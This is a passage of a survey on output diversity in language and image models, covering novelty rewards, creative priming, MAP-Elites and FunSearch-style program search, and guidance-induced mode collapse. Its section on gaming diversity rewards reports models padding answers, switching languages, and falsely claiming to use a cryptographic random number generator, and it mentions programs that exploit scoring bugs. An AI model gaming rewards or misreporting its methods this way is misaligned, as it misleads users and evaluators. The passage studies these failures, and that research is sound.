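*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a different correction, inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by how often that answer appears in the group. Take the earlier model that gives correct answer A 60% of the time, correct answer B 20% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. The scaled rewards are 1/0.6 = 1.67 for A, 1/0.2 = 5 for B and 0 for the wrong answer, with an average of 2. Multiplying each answer's probability by its advantage gives the direction of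 training:

A: 0.6 × (1.67 − 2) = −0.2  
B: 0.2 × (5 − 2) = 0.6  
wrong: 0.2 × (0 − 2) = −0.4

B's probability now rises relative to A's, the reverse of what happened under ordinary training. The process settles when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward, which here means A and B each have a probability of one half.

Sampling answers in proportion to their reward can produce mostly bad answers if many bad answers each get a small reward. Suppose a question has two good answers with a reward of 0.9 each and 100 bad ones with a reward of 0.1 each. The bad answers would make up 10/11.8, or 85%, of the output. The method therefore needs a reward function that gives bad answers zero.

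HypoSpace is a benchmark of problems with many valid solutions, all of which a program can list, so it can measure the share that a model finds. On causal graphs, the trained model found 43.9% of the valid solutions with the scaling and 16.0% with GRPO. The corresponding shares were 90.0% and 31.6% on three-dimensional structures, and 60.7% and 9.5% on logical rules for genetic data. In a search for drug-like molecules with a budget of 10,000 evaluations, the scaling found 1,580 molecules above a strict quality threshold, compared with 418 for an established method.

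These are tasks where a program can tell whether two answers are the same. Two stories are almost never identical, so every story in a group would appear once and the scaling would have no effect. A classifier like DARLING's could cluster the stories first, but its errors would then affect the frequencies. Frequency estimates from small groups are also noisy. On causal graphs, the model found 17.6% of solutions with groups of 4 and 43.9% with groups of 16, but only 25.6% with groups of 32 under the same limit on rare answers' rewards.

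### Can a model learn creativity from its own successes?

Albalak and colleagues object to rewarding creative answers directly, because training makes a rewarded answer more likely to recur, and an answer that recurs is no longer novel. They call this the creative paradox and argue that a model should learn the process behind creative answers instead of the answers themselves.

One method, creative priming, uses two models. The first writes a primer, a short piece of advice for answering the prompt, and the second reads the prompt and primer and writes the answer. Training updates only the primer model. For a prompt about the first thing a time traveller notices, the primer suggests an object that should not exist in that era, and the answer describes an obsidian tablet threaded with glowing metal.

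For each training prompt, the primer model writes eight primers, and the frozen model writes eight answers for each primer. A primer's reward multiplies measures of how good the answers are, how far they are from the frozen model's usual answers, and how much they differ from one another. The reward also includes a judge's score for the primer and a measure of how much the primer differs from other primers, which discourages generic advice.

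The comparison used 100 NoveltyBench prompts, with 64 answers to each. An answer counted as good if it scored at least as high as the original model's average for that prompt, and as novel if its cosine distance from the nearest of 64 ordinary answers was at least 0.2. All the trained methods in the table rewarded moving away from the usual answers. DGRPO, a GRPO version of Diversified DPO, multiplies gated quality by average distance.

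| Method | Quality (out of 100) | Distinct answers | Distinct answers that are good and novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 90.5 | 18.1 | – |
| Primers from an untrained model | 91.7 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| DGRPO | 77.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | 88.4 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Creative priming | 85.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

The trained primer model also worked with four commercial models that were not used in its training, which gave 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers with it as without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, went from 2.8 distinct answers to 28.5, and its quality score rose from 90.2 to 94.3. These gains are relative to repeated direct requests, which are a weak baseline. Verbalized sampling, which needs no training, gave more distinct answers than creative priming on two of the four models, but creative priming gave more answers that were both good and novel on all four. Combining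 the two methods gave 25.8 to 32.5 good and novel answers, more than either method alone.

These results show that creative priming works, but they are weaker evidence for the paradox. Albalak and colleagues fixed the set of usual answers before training, so an answer kept its novelty score even after the model learned to repeat it. The test prompts were also new, so no method could succeed merely by repeating answers rewarded in training. The test measured how well the habits learned with each method carried over to other prompts.

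One result counts against the argument. Albalak and colleagues used the DARLING model, which had been trained only to answer prompts, to write primers for the original Qwen model. The answers that were both good and novel had a Vendi score of 3.22, compared with 1.48 when an untrained model wrote the primers and 2.60 when the DARLING model answered directly. Rewarding particular answers had evidently taught the DARLING model something general about creativity. A model trained to write primers still scored higher, at 4.70.

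A test with larger groups gives the paradox more support. If rewarding answers has a built-in limit, more samples should eventually stop improving DGRPO. Its overall results peaked at 32 answers per prompt, still below creative priming, and were worse at 64. As the number of answers rose from 8 to 64, distance from the usual answers increased from 25.6 to 33.5 on a 100-point scale, but quality fell from 77.3 to 69.1. The same pattern could arise if more samples made the model better at exploiting flaws in its reward.

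Creative priming also gives each of the 64 answers a different primer, so the comparison varies both the prompt and the training method. A closer test would train a single model with the same rewards to write a primer and then answer it. Albalak and colleagues leave that for future work.

### How models game diversity rewards

Models can raise a diversity score without producing new ideas. Li and colleagues replaced DARLING's classifier with a score based on the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer. On mathematics problems, the model learned to switch languages or to add reflections on the problem's difficulty after its answer, neither of which added new mathematics. Its average pass@1 was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for ordinary GRPO.

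Measuring meaning does not prevent this by itself. When DQO's quality reward checked only the final answer, the model gave a correct answer and then added irrelevant text, which moved the response's embedding away from those of the other responses. Chen and colleagues then used a reward model to score the whole response, but this loses the certainty of an automatic check. Another remedy could be to measure difference only in the part of the response that solves the problem.

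DARLING's models padded their answers despite its classifier. One prompt asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. The DARLING version named three different shops in four answers, but added long explanations despite the instruction. Two answers recommended the same shop for different reasons, which Li and colleagues count as a meaningful difference, though it is of little use to someone who wanted only a name. When asked to pick a number, the model twice answered 53 and added a claim that it had used a cryptographically strong random number generator. The setup included no such generator, so the padding also made the answer less accurate.

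In Albalak and colleagues' comparison, answers averaged 261 tokens for the original model, 410 for DARLING and 23 for DGRPO. Both methods also changed the frequency of common words such as "the" and "of" more than creative priming did, so some of their measured novelty was probably a change of style.

Novelty rewards can also reward noise. A misspelling or strange phrase is improbable under a frozen reference model, so it can raise a surprise score as much as a new solution method can. The correctness gate of Maniparambil and colleagues rejects noise that makes the final answer wrong, but it doesn't reject noise in the reasoning if the answer is still correct.

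## What does quality-diversity search add?

Novelty rewards train a model to give unusual answers more often. Quality-diversity search usually leaves the model unchanged and builds a collection of its outputs, keeping the best one found in each of many categories. It creates new outputs by altering those already in the collection, so many small changes can lead to an idea that the model would almost never produce in one attempt.

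The approach grew out of a problem with pursuing a goal directly. Suppose a search program designs controllers for a robot in a maze and scores each one by how close the robot gets to the exit. If a dead end runs beside the exit, controllers that steer the robot into it score well, and the program keeps refining them. The real route first leads away from the exit, so controllers that start the robot along it score badly, and the program discards them. Researchers call such problems deceptive.

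Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search, described in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), ignores the goal and favours behaviour unlike anything seen so far. In the maze, it would favour robots that end up somewhere new, and the search would stop when one happened to reach the exit. Mouret and Clune write in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) that this can work better than chasing the goal on deceptive problems, but works poorly when there are very many ways to behave differently. Writing is an extreme case, because almost any random string of words is new.

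### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune's own algorithm, MAP-Elites, looks for quality as well as novelty. The user chooses a performance score and one or more descriptors, which are features that sort solutions into categories. Two descriptors make a grid. The program puts some random solutions in the grid and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick an occupied cell at random and copy its solution.
2. Alter the copy, which is called mutation.
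3. Work out the new solution's score and its cell.
4. Put it in that cell if the cell is empty or the occupant has a lower score. Otherwise, discard it.

Solutions therefore compete only with others in the same cell. For example, a grid for poems might have three tones (happy, dark and reflective) and three forms (haiku, limerick and sonnet). The table shows four attempted insertions, with invented scores out of 10.

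| Attempt | Parent | New poem | Score | Result | Cells filled | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Dark haiku | 6 | Fills an empty cell | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | Dark haiku | Happy limerick | 4 | Fills an empty cell | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | Dark haiku | Dark haiku | 5 | Discarded | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | Happy limerick | Dark haiku | 8 | Replaces the first haiku | 2 | 12 |

A search that kept only the best poem would have thrown away the limerick that led to the best haiku. Mouret and Clune cite an earlier experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than a separate search for that cell did.

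Researchers usually report coverage, the share of cells filled (here 2/9, or 22%), and the QD-score, the sum of the scores in those cells (here 12). Many weak entries can produce a high QD-score. Nine poems that score 3 total 27, while three that score 8 total only 24. Setting a minimum score for entry would prevent this.

Mouret and Clune also point out that MAP-Elites is unnecessary if the user can aim directly at a cell. A robot designer can't simply ask for a fast robot of a given height and weight, but a language model's user can aim at a cell by describing it in the prompt, for example by asking for a dark haiku.

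### Language models as writers and judges

To use MAP-Elites for writing, a program has to alter a text sensibly, judge its quality and recognise its category. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) used language models for all three. One model read a few texts and wrote a similar one. A second model judged whether the new text was good or on topic, and the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" gave the quality score. The program used the same method to place texts on scales such as romance to horror.

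The team tested the method on opinions about vegetables and stories about a spy and a politician, with 2,000 attempts per run. It beat every alternative on the judging model's scores, but human raters saw less of a difference. The QD-score based on their quality ratings and the categories they recognised was 0.772 for quality-diversity search, 0.767 for repeated sampling from a fixed prompt with three handwritten examples, and 0.650 for a search for quality alone. The fixed prompt's texts had a higher average quality rating (4.13, against 3.90 for quality-diversity search). The raters were the paper's authors and some colleagues, who did not know which method had produced each text.

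Another test used GPT-4 to write and judge poems on a grid of five forms and five tones. After 200 attempts, the QD-score was 130 for the search and 76 for poems written without instructions about form or tone. But the search left some cells empty, including limericks. The team then added instructions to write in a randomly chosen form and tone. With these, the search only matched a method that gave GPT-4 such instructions without search, although it beat that method with an older version of GPT-4. This supports Mouret and Clune's point about aiming directly at a cell.

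These results are from 2023, and later methods fill more of the grid. In *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) replace written instructions with evolved lists of numbers that the model receives before the request. About 32,000 numbers steer a frozen model with 70 billion parameters. On programming and creative writing, this gave 46.4% higher coverage and a 41.4% higher QD-score than Bradley and colleagues' method. The QD-score rose slightly less than coverage, so the gain seems to have come from filling more cells rather than from better work in each.

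### Searching for programs

Computer programs suit this kind of search better than poems do, because another program can often check them. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly tries to improve one function inside a larger program. One task was to find large cap sets, which are sets of points on a grid with three positions in each dimension, where no three points lie on a line, even one that wraps around the edges. The evolved function gave each point a priority, and a fixed program added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line.

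FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands, which stops one early success from taking over the whole collection. To get a new program, it picks an island and shows the model two of that island's programs in order of score. Periodically, it clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each one with a copy of a top program from a surviving island. With about a million samples, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before.

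FunSearch can try strange ideas with little risk because a cap set is easy to check. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so checking 512 points means looking up 130,816 third points, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. FunSearch discards any program that runs too long or produces an invalid set, so a wrong idea only wastes a little computing time. The language model can therefore be wrong most of the time and the final result will still be reliable.

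But an automatic check may cover less than the user needs. FunSearch also evolved rules for packing items into bins, and a good score on test cases doesn't prove that a rule will work as well on other cases. Programs can also score well by exploiting mistakes in the scoring code. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) uses a second AI agent to look for such programs and reject them.

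Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it can evolve entire codebases, using a fast Gemini model to explore many ideas and a more powerful one for deeper suggestions. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on many of 67 mathematics problems and sometimes improved on it.

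MAP-Elites and island models inspired AlphaEvolve's database, but *ThetaEvolve* (2025) points out that Novikov and colleagues give no further details. OpenEvolve, an open-source version, gives each island its own MAP-Elites grid. *RankEvolve* (2026) uses this design to evolve search-engine algorithms, and sorts programs by length and by how much their text differs from the rest of the population. Both descriptors are crude because adding a few useless lines could move a program into an empty cell of the grid.

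Even so, the MAP-Elites grid seems to help. *CodeEvolve* (2025) tested its system with and without the grid and needed it to surpass AlphaEvolve's results. Exchanging programs between islands also helped, but too much exchange reduced diversity. *AgenticEvolve* (October 2026) still uses a grid on each island and exchanges programs between neighbouring islands.

### Keeping alternative solutions during training

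The results of a search can also become training data. *EliteReplay* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) uses them to stop GRPO from narrowing a model to one way of solving each problem. The task was to turn questions into SQL database queries, where several different queries can give the same correct result.

Before training, the team ran MAP-Elites on 1,000 questions with a frozen 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 base model. Another language model had listed 24 approaches, and it sorted the queries among them. For each question, the Qwen model wrote 8 queries and then 64 variations, with priority given to approaches not yet in the archive. Only queries that returned the right result could enter the archive, and a shorter query replaced a longer one in the same cell.

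During training, the model practises archived queries alongside GRPO:

loss = 0.95 × GRPO loss + 0.05 × replay loss.

The replay loss is the average of −log π(token) over a batch of archived queries, so it falls as the model makes those queries more probable. On BIRD, a set of questions about real databases, the base model had a pass@1 of 25.3% and a pass@128 of 73.6%. GRPO lowered pass@128 to 67.9%, and its 128 samples per question contained an average of 3.0 distinct correct strategies. The table compares three ways of adding archived queries.

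| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@128 | Distinct correct strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EliteReplay | 52.5% | 74.8% | 9.1 |
| Replay of ordinary correct samples | 51.7% | 75.6% | 7.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the archive, then GRPO | 56.9% | 68.5% | 3.0 |

Replaying ordinary samples from the base model accounted for most of the extra variety, and the quality-diversity search added another 1.7 strategies. Training on the archive before GRPO but not during it had no lasting effect on variety. It gave the highest pass@1 on BIRD, though, so keeping the variety made single answers somewhat less reliable there. On Spider, a set of questions about databases not used in training, EliteReplay had a pass@1 of 78.6%, compared with at most 76.2% for GRPO and three other methods meant to preserve variety or raise pass@k.

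The variety is useful when a question has two valid meanings. On a set of such questions, 128 samples from EliteReplay included correct queries for both meanings 27.0% of the time, compared with 14.2% for the best of those other methods and 4.2% for GRPO. The untrained base model did better than all of them, at 37.0%.

The search generated 72,000 queries to fill 2,708 cells. The first 8,000 filled 1,132 of them, so later queries were much less productive. The search added about 70% to the 102,400 answers that GRPO generated during training. Moussa and colleagues tested only one model and trained it only on SQL. Their check also compares results on a single database, where a wrong query can sometimes return the right result by luck.

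### Evolving the training problems

Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026), in *DéjàQ*, fill the archive with mathematics problems instead of solutions. The descriptor is the setting of the problem, such as professional or recreational, and the score is its learnability,

p(1 − p),

where p is the chance that the model solves it. Learnability is 0 if the model always or never succeeds and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time. As training proceeds, the model rewrites problems from the archive by changing the setting, adding irrelevant sentences, or changing the mathematics and working out a new answer.

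With all three kinds of rewriting, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 88.0% to 94.1%. Training on the original problem templates alone lowered it to 85.4%. On the MATH-500 competition problems, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%, which is within the margin of error. Röpke and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results suggest that varied problems can make a model more reliable but don't show whether its answers become more varied.

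Many of the evolved problems were faulty. GPT-5-mini judged 43.7% of the problem-answer pairs invalid when the original model used all three kinds of rewriting, and 36.6% when the trained model did. Problems with high learnability scores were less likely to be invalid for the original model but more likely to be invalid for the trained model, even though the score should filter out impossible problems, which the model never gets right.

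A faulty problem can score well because it is ambiguous. In one example from the paper, a fog bank crosses a city while its speed "decreases uniformly" to half its starting value. The recorded answer of 384 minutes is right if the speed falls steadily over time, but if it falls steadily with distance, the answer is about 399. If a model chose each reading half the time, this problem would get the highest possible learnability score.

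The search also uses more computing power than ordinary training. Average use of the processors that generate text rose from 3.2% with ordinary training to 51.7% with the full method. Runs with rewriting were consistently slower, but Röpke and colleagues don't report run times because other users' work on the shared computers made them vary too much.

### Evolving a set of prompts

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, search for system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. Their method, SEPO, builds a set of ten and picks one at random for each answer. In each of ten rounds, a language model proposes new prompts by revising earlier ones, and the program adds the prompt I with the largest value of

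min D(I, J), provided that Q(I) ≥ τ.

The minimum is over all prompts J already in the set, and D measures how differently two prompts make the model behave, based on its token probabilities. Q is the average quality of the answers and τ is the quality gate. Counting the default prompt as a J also pushes the search away from the model's usual answers. SEPO compares behaviour directly, so it needs no grid of categories.

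The table shows an LLM judge's 1-to-5 scores, averaged across three models and four sets of tasks. The judge rated novelty relative to answers from ordinary sampling, so that method's novelty score is 1.00.

| Method | Quality | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 3.72 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Verbalized sampling | 2.35 | 2.38 | 3.67 |
| Ten prompts without a search | 3.50 | 2.95 | 3.05 |
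| SEPO | 3.30 | 3.43 | 3.34 |

Ten prompts that a language model wrote without search provided 68% of SEPO's gain in diversity and 88% of its gain in novelty. The search added the rest but lowered quality by a further 0.20 points.

SEPO took 640 calls to the model that proposes prompts and less than 30 minutes on two consumer graphics cards. To find out what the revisions contributed, the team generated 640 independent prompts and chose ten with SEPO's selection rule. On one set of creative requests, the smallest model's answers were both good and novel 51.5% of the time with these ten prompts and 48.1% with SEPO. Revision mainly increased diversity, by 1.08 points. Choosing prompts by their effect on the model therefore seems to matter more than evolving them, at least when someone wants a single good and novel answer.

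Prompts found by searching with one model can be reused with others. Prompts found with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised the diversity of a 32-billion-parameter version's answers by 1.28 points and lowered their quality by only 0.11 points. Chen and colleagues did not ask people to rate the answers.

### Poor categories and mistaken judges

A search with a grid depends heavily on the chosen descriptors. When Bradley and colleagues sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted. Language models can suggest categories, as in EliteReplay, but those may have gaps too. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) avoids fixed categories in its search for language models with different skills. It describes each model by the tasks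 that model can solve, and evolves the tasks as well. The kinds of variety this search can detect still depend on the tasks.

Mistakes by the judge can accumulate in the archive. Bradley and colleagues found that their model's quality scores agreed less with human ratings when the scores were above 0.995, a range that long searches for high scores tend to reach. Suppose a judge gives full marks to 1 in 100 bad poems. If 100 bad poems compete for a cell, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets full marks, and once such a poem is in the cell, nothing can replace it. Guo and colleagues periodically rescore the archive, which can remove lucky scores but doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time.

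High coverage is also weak evidence of quality when the standard is low. *Diverse Prompts* (Santos, Julia and Nascimento, 2025) used MAP-Elites to find prompts with different numbers of examples and reasoning steps. Prompts with accuracy above 55% covered more than 60% of the grid in 21 of 28 runs, compared with 6 of 28 for random search. But most of the tasks had only two possible answers, and the team tested each prompt on 50 questions, so random guessing would pass the 55% threshold about 24% of the time. On a logic task with three possible answers, one model's archive filled 96% of the cells, but only 20% contained a prompt above the threshold.

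Even a grid full of good work ensures variety only in the chosen categories. For example, nine good poems could cover every combination of three tones and three forms but all be about a lighthouse.

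## Why do image models repeat themselves, and what restores variety?

Image models also tend to produce similar images for the same request. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked a model trained with reinforcement learning for a photo of a beautiful young woman and got nearly the same expression and viewpoint each time. Training on scores causes some of this sameness, as it does in language models. Guidance, a setting that most image generators use for every picture, also reduces variety, even without further training.

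### From noise to an image

During training, a program mixes a real image x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = α_t x₀ + σ_t ε.

Here t runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise), while α_t falls from 1 to 0 and σ_t rises from 0 to 1. A diffusion model learns to predict ε from the mixture, the noise level and the prompt. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean image:

estimated image = (x_t − σ_t × predicted noise) / α_t.

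At high noise levels, many different images could have produced the same mixture, so the estimate is a blurry average. The sampler therefore moves in small steps, often dozens of them, each time remixing the estimated image and the predicted noise at a slightly lower noise level. A flow model instead learns a velocity, the direction and speed at which the mixture should change, and the sampler follows it from noise to image.

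Many samplers add no randomness after the starting noise, so that noise and the prompt fully determine the image. The early steps set the overall layout, and the later ones add detail. When Liu and colleagues generated images that shared some of their steps, the first third accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity.

### Classifier-free guidance

A model can follow its prompt too loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed a remedy that needs predictions both with and without the prompt. One model can supply both if developers delete the prompt from some of the training examples, usually 10% to 20%. At each step, the sampler combines the two predictions:

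guided noise = ε(x_t, no prompt) + γ × [ε(x_t, prompt) − ε(x_t, no prompt)],

where γ is the guidance weight. A weight of 1 gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and a higher weight exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes. (Ho and Salimans use γ − 1 as the weight, so their 0 is 1 here.)

Tests of the method used ImageNet, a large collection of photos labelled by what they show. The Inception score rises when a classifier can recognise the generated images confidently. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones, so both poor quality and missing variety raise it. As the weight rose from 1 to 1.3, the Inception score improved from 82 to 158 and FID from 7.3 to 2.4. At a weight of 5, the Inception score reached 421, but FID worsened to 21.5.

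The idea behind the formula is to sample from

p(x | c) × p(c | x)^(γ − 1), rescaled to add up to 1,

where p(x | c) is the distribution of images for prompt c, and p(c | x) is the chance that image x has c as its caption. Suppose all images lie on a line, and those with the caption "a crane" form two tight clusters of equal size, wading birds at −1 and building machines at +1. A picture of a machine has a 90% chance of having this caption. A picture of a bird has only a 60% chance, because some similar pictures have the caption "a heron". The chance p(c | x), averaged over the output, serves as the match to the prompt.

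| Guidance weight γ | Machines | Birds | Match to prompt | Standard deviation of position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 75% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 78% | 0.98 |
| 5 | 84% | 16% | 85% | 0.74 |
| 10 | 97% | 3% | 89% | 0.31 |

Raising the weight improves the match by almost eliminating the birds, even though they make up half of the training images with this caption.

Real samplers only approximate this distribution. In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) prove that their output can differ considerably from it. In one example, two classes of image occupy separate ranges on a line. Every image in the chosen class's range has p(c | x) equal to 1, so raising it to a power changes nothing. Yet as the guidance weight rises, the sampler's output concentrates towards the edge of that range furthest from the other class. The paper also shows that when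 the model's predictions contain even small errors, a large weight can push samples outside the range of real images, which may explain why very strong guidance distorts pictures.

### When guidance removes variety

In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (2024), Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues simulated the whole process in one dimension, with error-free predictions and two clusters of data matching the prompt. A guidance weight of 6 almost eliminated one cluster. Switching guidance off at high noise levels restored that cluster, while switching guidance off at low noise levels made little difference.

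Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, explain this with a mathematical model of unequal clusters. While the noise is high, the predictions reflect only the average of the clusters. Guidance pulls samples towards an exaggerated version of that average, which favours the larger cluster. As the noise falls, each sample settles into a cluster. By then few samples are near the smaller cluster, although guidance does not weaken its pull on those that are. In the final steps, guidance pulls the samples within each cluster closer together.

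Their experiments fit this account. When guidance was strong early in the process, most pictures of a clean bathroom had large windows and cool colours. Strong guidance late made the flying cars in a city scene nearly identical.

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, derive an exact solution for a case where the images for a prompt form several clusters but the model's unprompted images form only one broad cluster. In this case, guidance exaggerates the features of each cluster and also pulls samples towards one central image, the one the sampler would produce from a starting noise of zero. They prove that this pull has a limit, however high the guidance weight is.

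A test of the prediction used prompts whose images split about evenly between two options without guidance, such as a subject facing left or right. With the model FLUX-Klein-9B, raising the guidance weight increased the share of images that matched the central image, but some images still showed the other option even at high weights. The central image was approximated because starting from exactly zero noise often produced broken pictures.

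One-dimensional examples may exaggerate how much guidance distorts a model's output. *Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) shows that guidance shifts the average and shrinks the variance of clustered data, but that these distortions fade when the data have very many dimensions.

### Changing the guidance schedule

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend using guidance only at middle noise levels. On ImageNet, their best setting for the large model EDM2-XXL applied guidance in 6 of 32 steps and improved FID from 1.81 to 1.40, a record at the time. Most of the improvement came from recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images the model covers. Precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, hardly changed.

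Jin and colleagues instead raise the weight gradually until the middle of the process and then lower it. The table compares the schedules at a guidance weight of 9. ImageReward is a quality score from a reward model, and higher is better in every column.

| Schedule | ImageReward, 10 steps | Diversity, 10 steps | ImageReward, 20 steps | Diversity, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.22 | 1.08 | 0.82 | 1.20 |
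| Middle steps only | 0.72 | 1.16 | 0.86 | 1.20 |
| Rising, then falling | 0.93 | 1.22 | 1.05 | 1.23 |

The new schedule helps most where constant guidance works badly. At a weight of 3 with 10 steps, it gave only slightly higher diversity than constant guidance (1.09, compared with 1.07) and a slightly lower ImageReward (0.86, compared with 0.89). The diversity measure may also count damage to the images as variety. With constant guidance and 10 steps, measured diversity rose from 1.07 to 1.11 as the weight increased from 3 to 7, although the theory predicts a fall. Over the same range, colours became much more saturated and FID worsened.

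### Noise in the prompt

Condition-annealed sampling (CADS), which Sadat and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves the guidance formula alone and adds noise to the prompt's embedding:

noisy prompt = √a × prompt + s × √(1 − a) × random noise,

where s sets the strength of the noise and a rises from 0 to 1 during sampling. The sampler therefore knows little about the prompt while it chooses the layout, and follows the prompt normally by the end. According to Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, Sadat's team found that varying the guidance weight gave rather poor results by itself and that good scores required noise in the prompt. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' own FID results show that a simple on-off schedule can also work well.

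### Images that repel one another

Particle guidance generates several images together and, at each step, pushes each one away from those it resembles. It needs a lot of memory, which *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) calls prohibitive. *Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance* (2026) introduces a successor called EDDY. In tests on two FLUX models and Stable Diffusion XL, EDDY applied the push only in the first 20% of steps, before the image's layout is settled.

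Pushing pairs of images apart can still leave a batch in two tight groups. DQO uses a determinant to prevent the same problem when training language models. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) also uses a determinant, spreading out the whole batch of images before sampling begins. It adjusts the starting noise using the model's one-step prediction of each finished image, which already shows the rough layout and main colours.

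The method in *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) also chooses better starting noise. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older model, it increased diversity at every guidance weight from 3.5 to 7.5, but diversity still fell as the weight rose. The method in *Don't Settle at the Mode!* steers each image using the model's own internal features. On FLUX.1-dev, it produced more varied images than ordinary sampling in about the same time, without weakening the match to the prompt.

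These tests used different models, prompts and measures, so they do not show which method is best. *T-DIG* (2026) points out that training-free methods work less well on models distilled to produce an image in a few steps. Most of these methods also increase only one kind of variety, chosen in advance. T-DIG lets the user describe in words what should vary, so a furniture designer could ask for chairs of different shapes in the same colour.

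### How preference scores narrow style

Developers also use reinforcement learning to make images more attractive. Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for flow models, adds random noise during sampling so that training can compare different images for the same prompt. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) explains that reward models tend to give higher scores to particular styles, compositions or colour schemes, and that repeated training moves the image model towards them.

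Liu and colleagues describe the process with an equation. Suppose a model's images for one prompt fall into several kinds, or modes. If w_k is the share of images in mode k and r_k is their average reward, then

dw_k/dt = w_k × (r_k − average reward over all modes),

where t is now training time. It follows that the ratio between two modes changes by a factor of exp((r₁ − r₂)t). If pictures of elephants from the front average 0.81 and pictures from the side 0.80, the ratio grows 2.7 times by t = 100 and 148 times by t = 500. Even a tiny preference for one view will eventually almost eliminate the other. A KL penalty can stop this process, but a reward model that scores one image at a time can't, because it gives the hundredth front view the same score as the first.

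### Preference mode collapse and DivGenBench

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, call this narrowing preference mode collapse. To measure it, they built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts divided equally among four kinds of variety:

- Identity prompts describe people of different ages, ethnicities and features, and the score is the average similarity between faces.
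- Style prompts name one of 27 art styles, and the score estimates how much of the variety in a collection of real paintings the images cover.
- Layout prompts ask for between two and five objects, and the score measures how much their positions differ between images for the same prompt.
- Tonal prompts ask for different levels of brightness, contrast and saturation, and the score measures how widely these vary.

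Only the layout score compares images made from the same prompt. The other three scores mostly test whether a model can produce the variety specified in the prompts, so they measure control as well as diversity.

The reward model in these experiments, HPS-v2.1, converts the image and the prompt into embeddings and scores their cosine similarity. It overrates smooth, glossy images. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of a glossy picture, bringing it closer to human judgement. Their method, D²-Align, learns a correction b to the prompt's embedding e instead of relying on a hand-picked word:

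corrected embedding = (e − b) + 1.5 × [(e + b) − (e − b)].

This has the same form as the guidance formula. If we ignore the step that rescales e + b and e − b to length 1, it simplifies to e + 2b. Training first adjusts b so that images from the unchanged generator score high, then freezes b and trains the generator on the corrected reward. Because these images already score well, making every image glossy probably raises the reward less than it would without the correction.

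The table shows results for FLUX.1-dev. GenEval tests whether an image contains the objects in the prompt, and DanceGRPO is another version of GRPO for images. Higher scores are better, except for face similarity.

| Model | HPS-v2.1 | GenEval | Face similarity | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
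| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO with the correction | 0.319 | 0.641 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

Flow-GRPO achieved the highest preference score but lost three quarters of the original model's style coverage. It also became worse at drawing the requested objects, so the loss of variety did not make it more reliable. D²-Align improved the preference score and all four measures of variety but scored slightly lower on GenEval.

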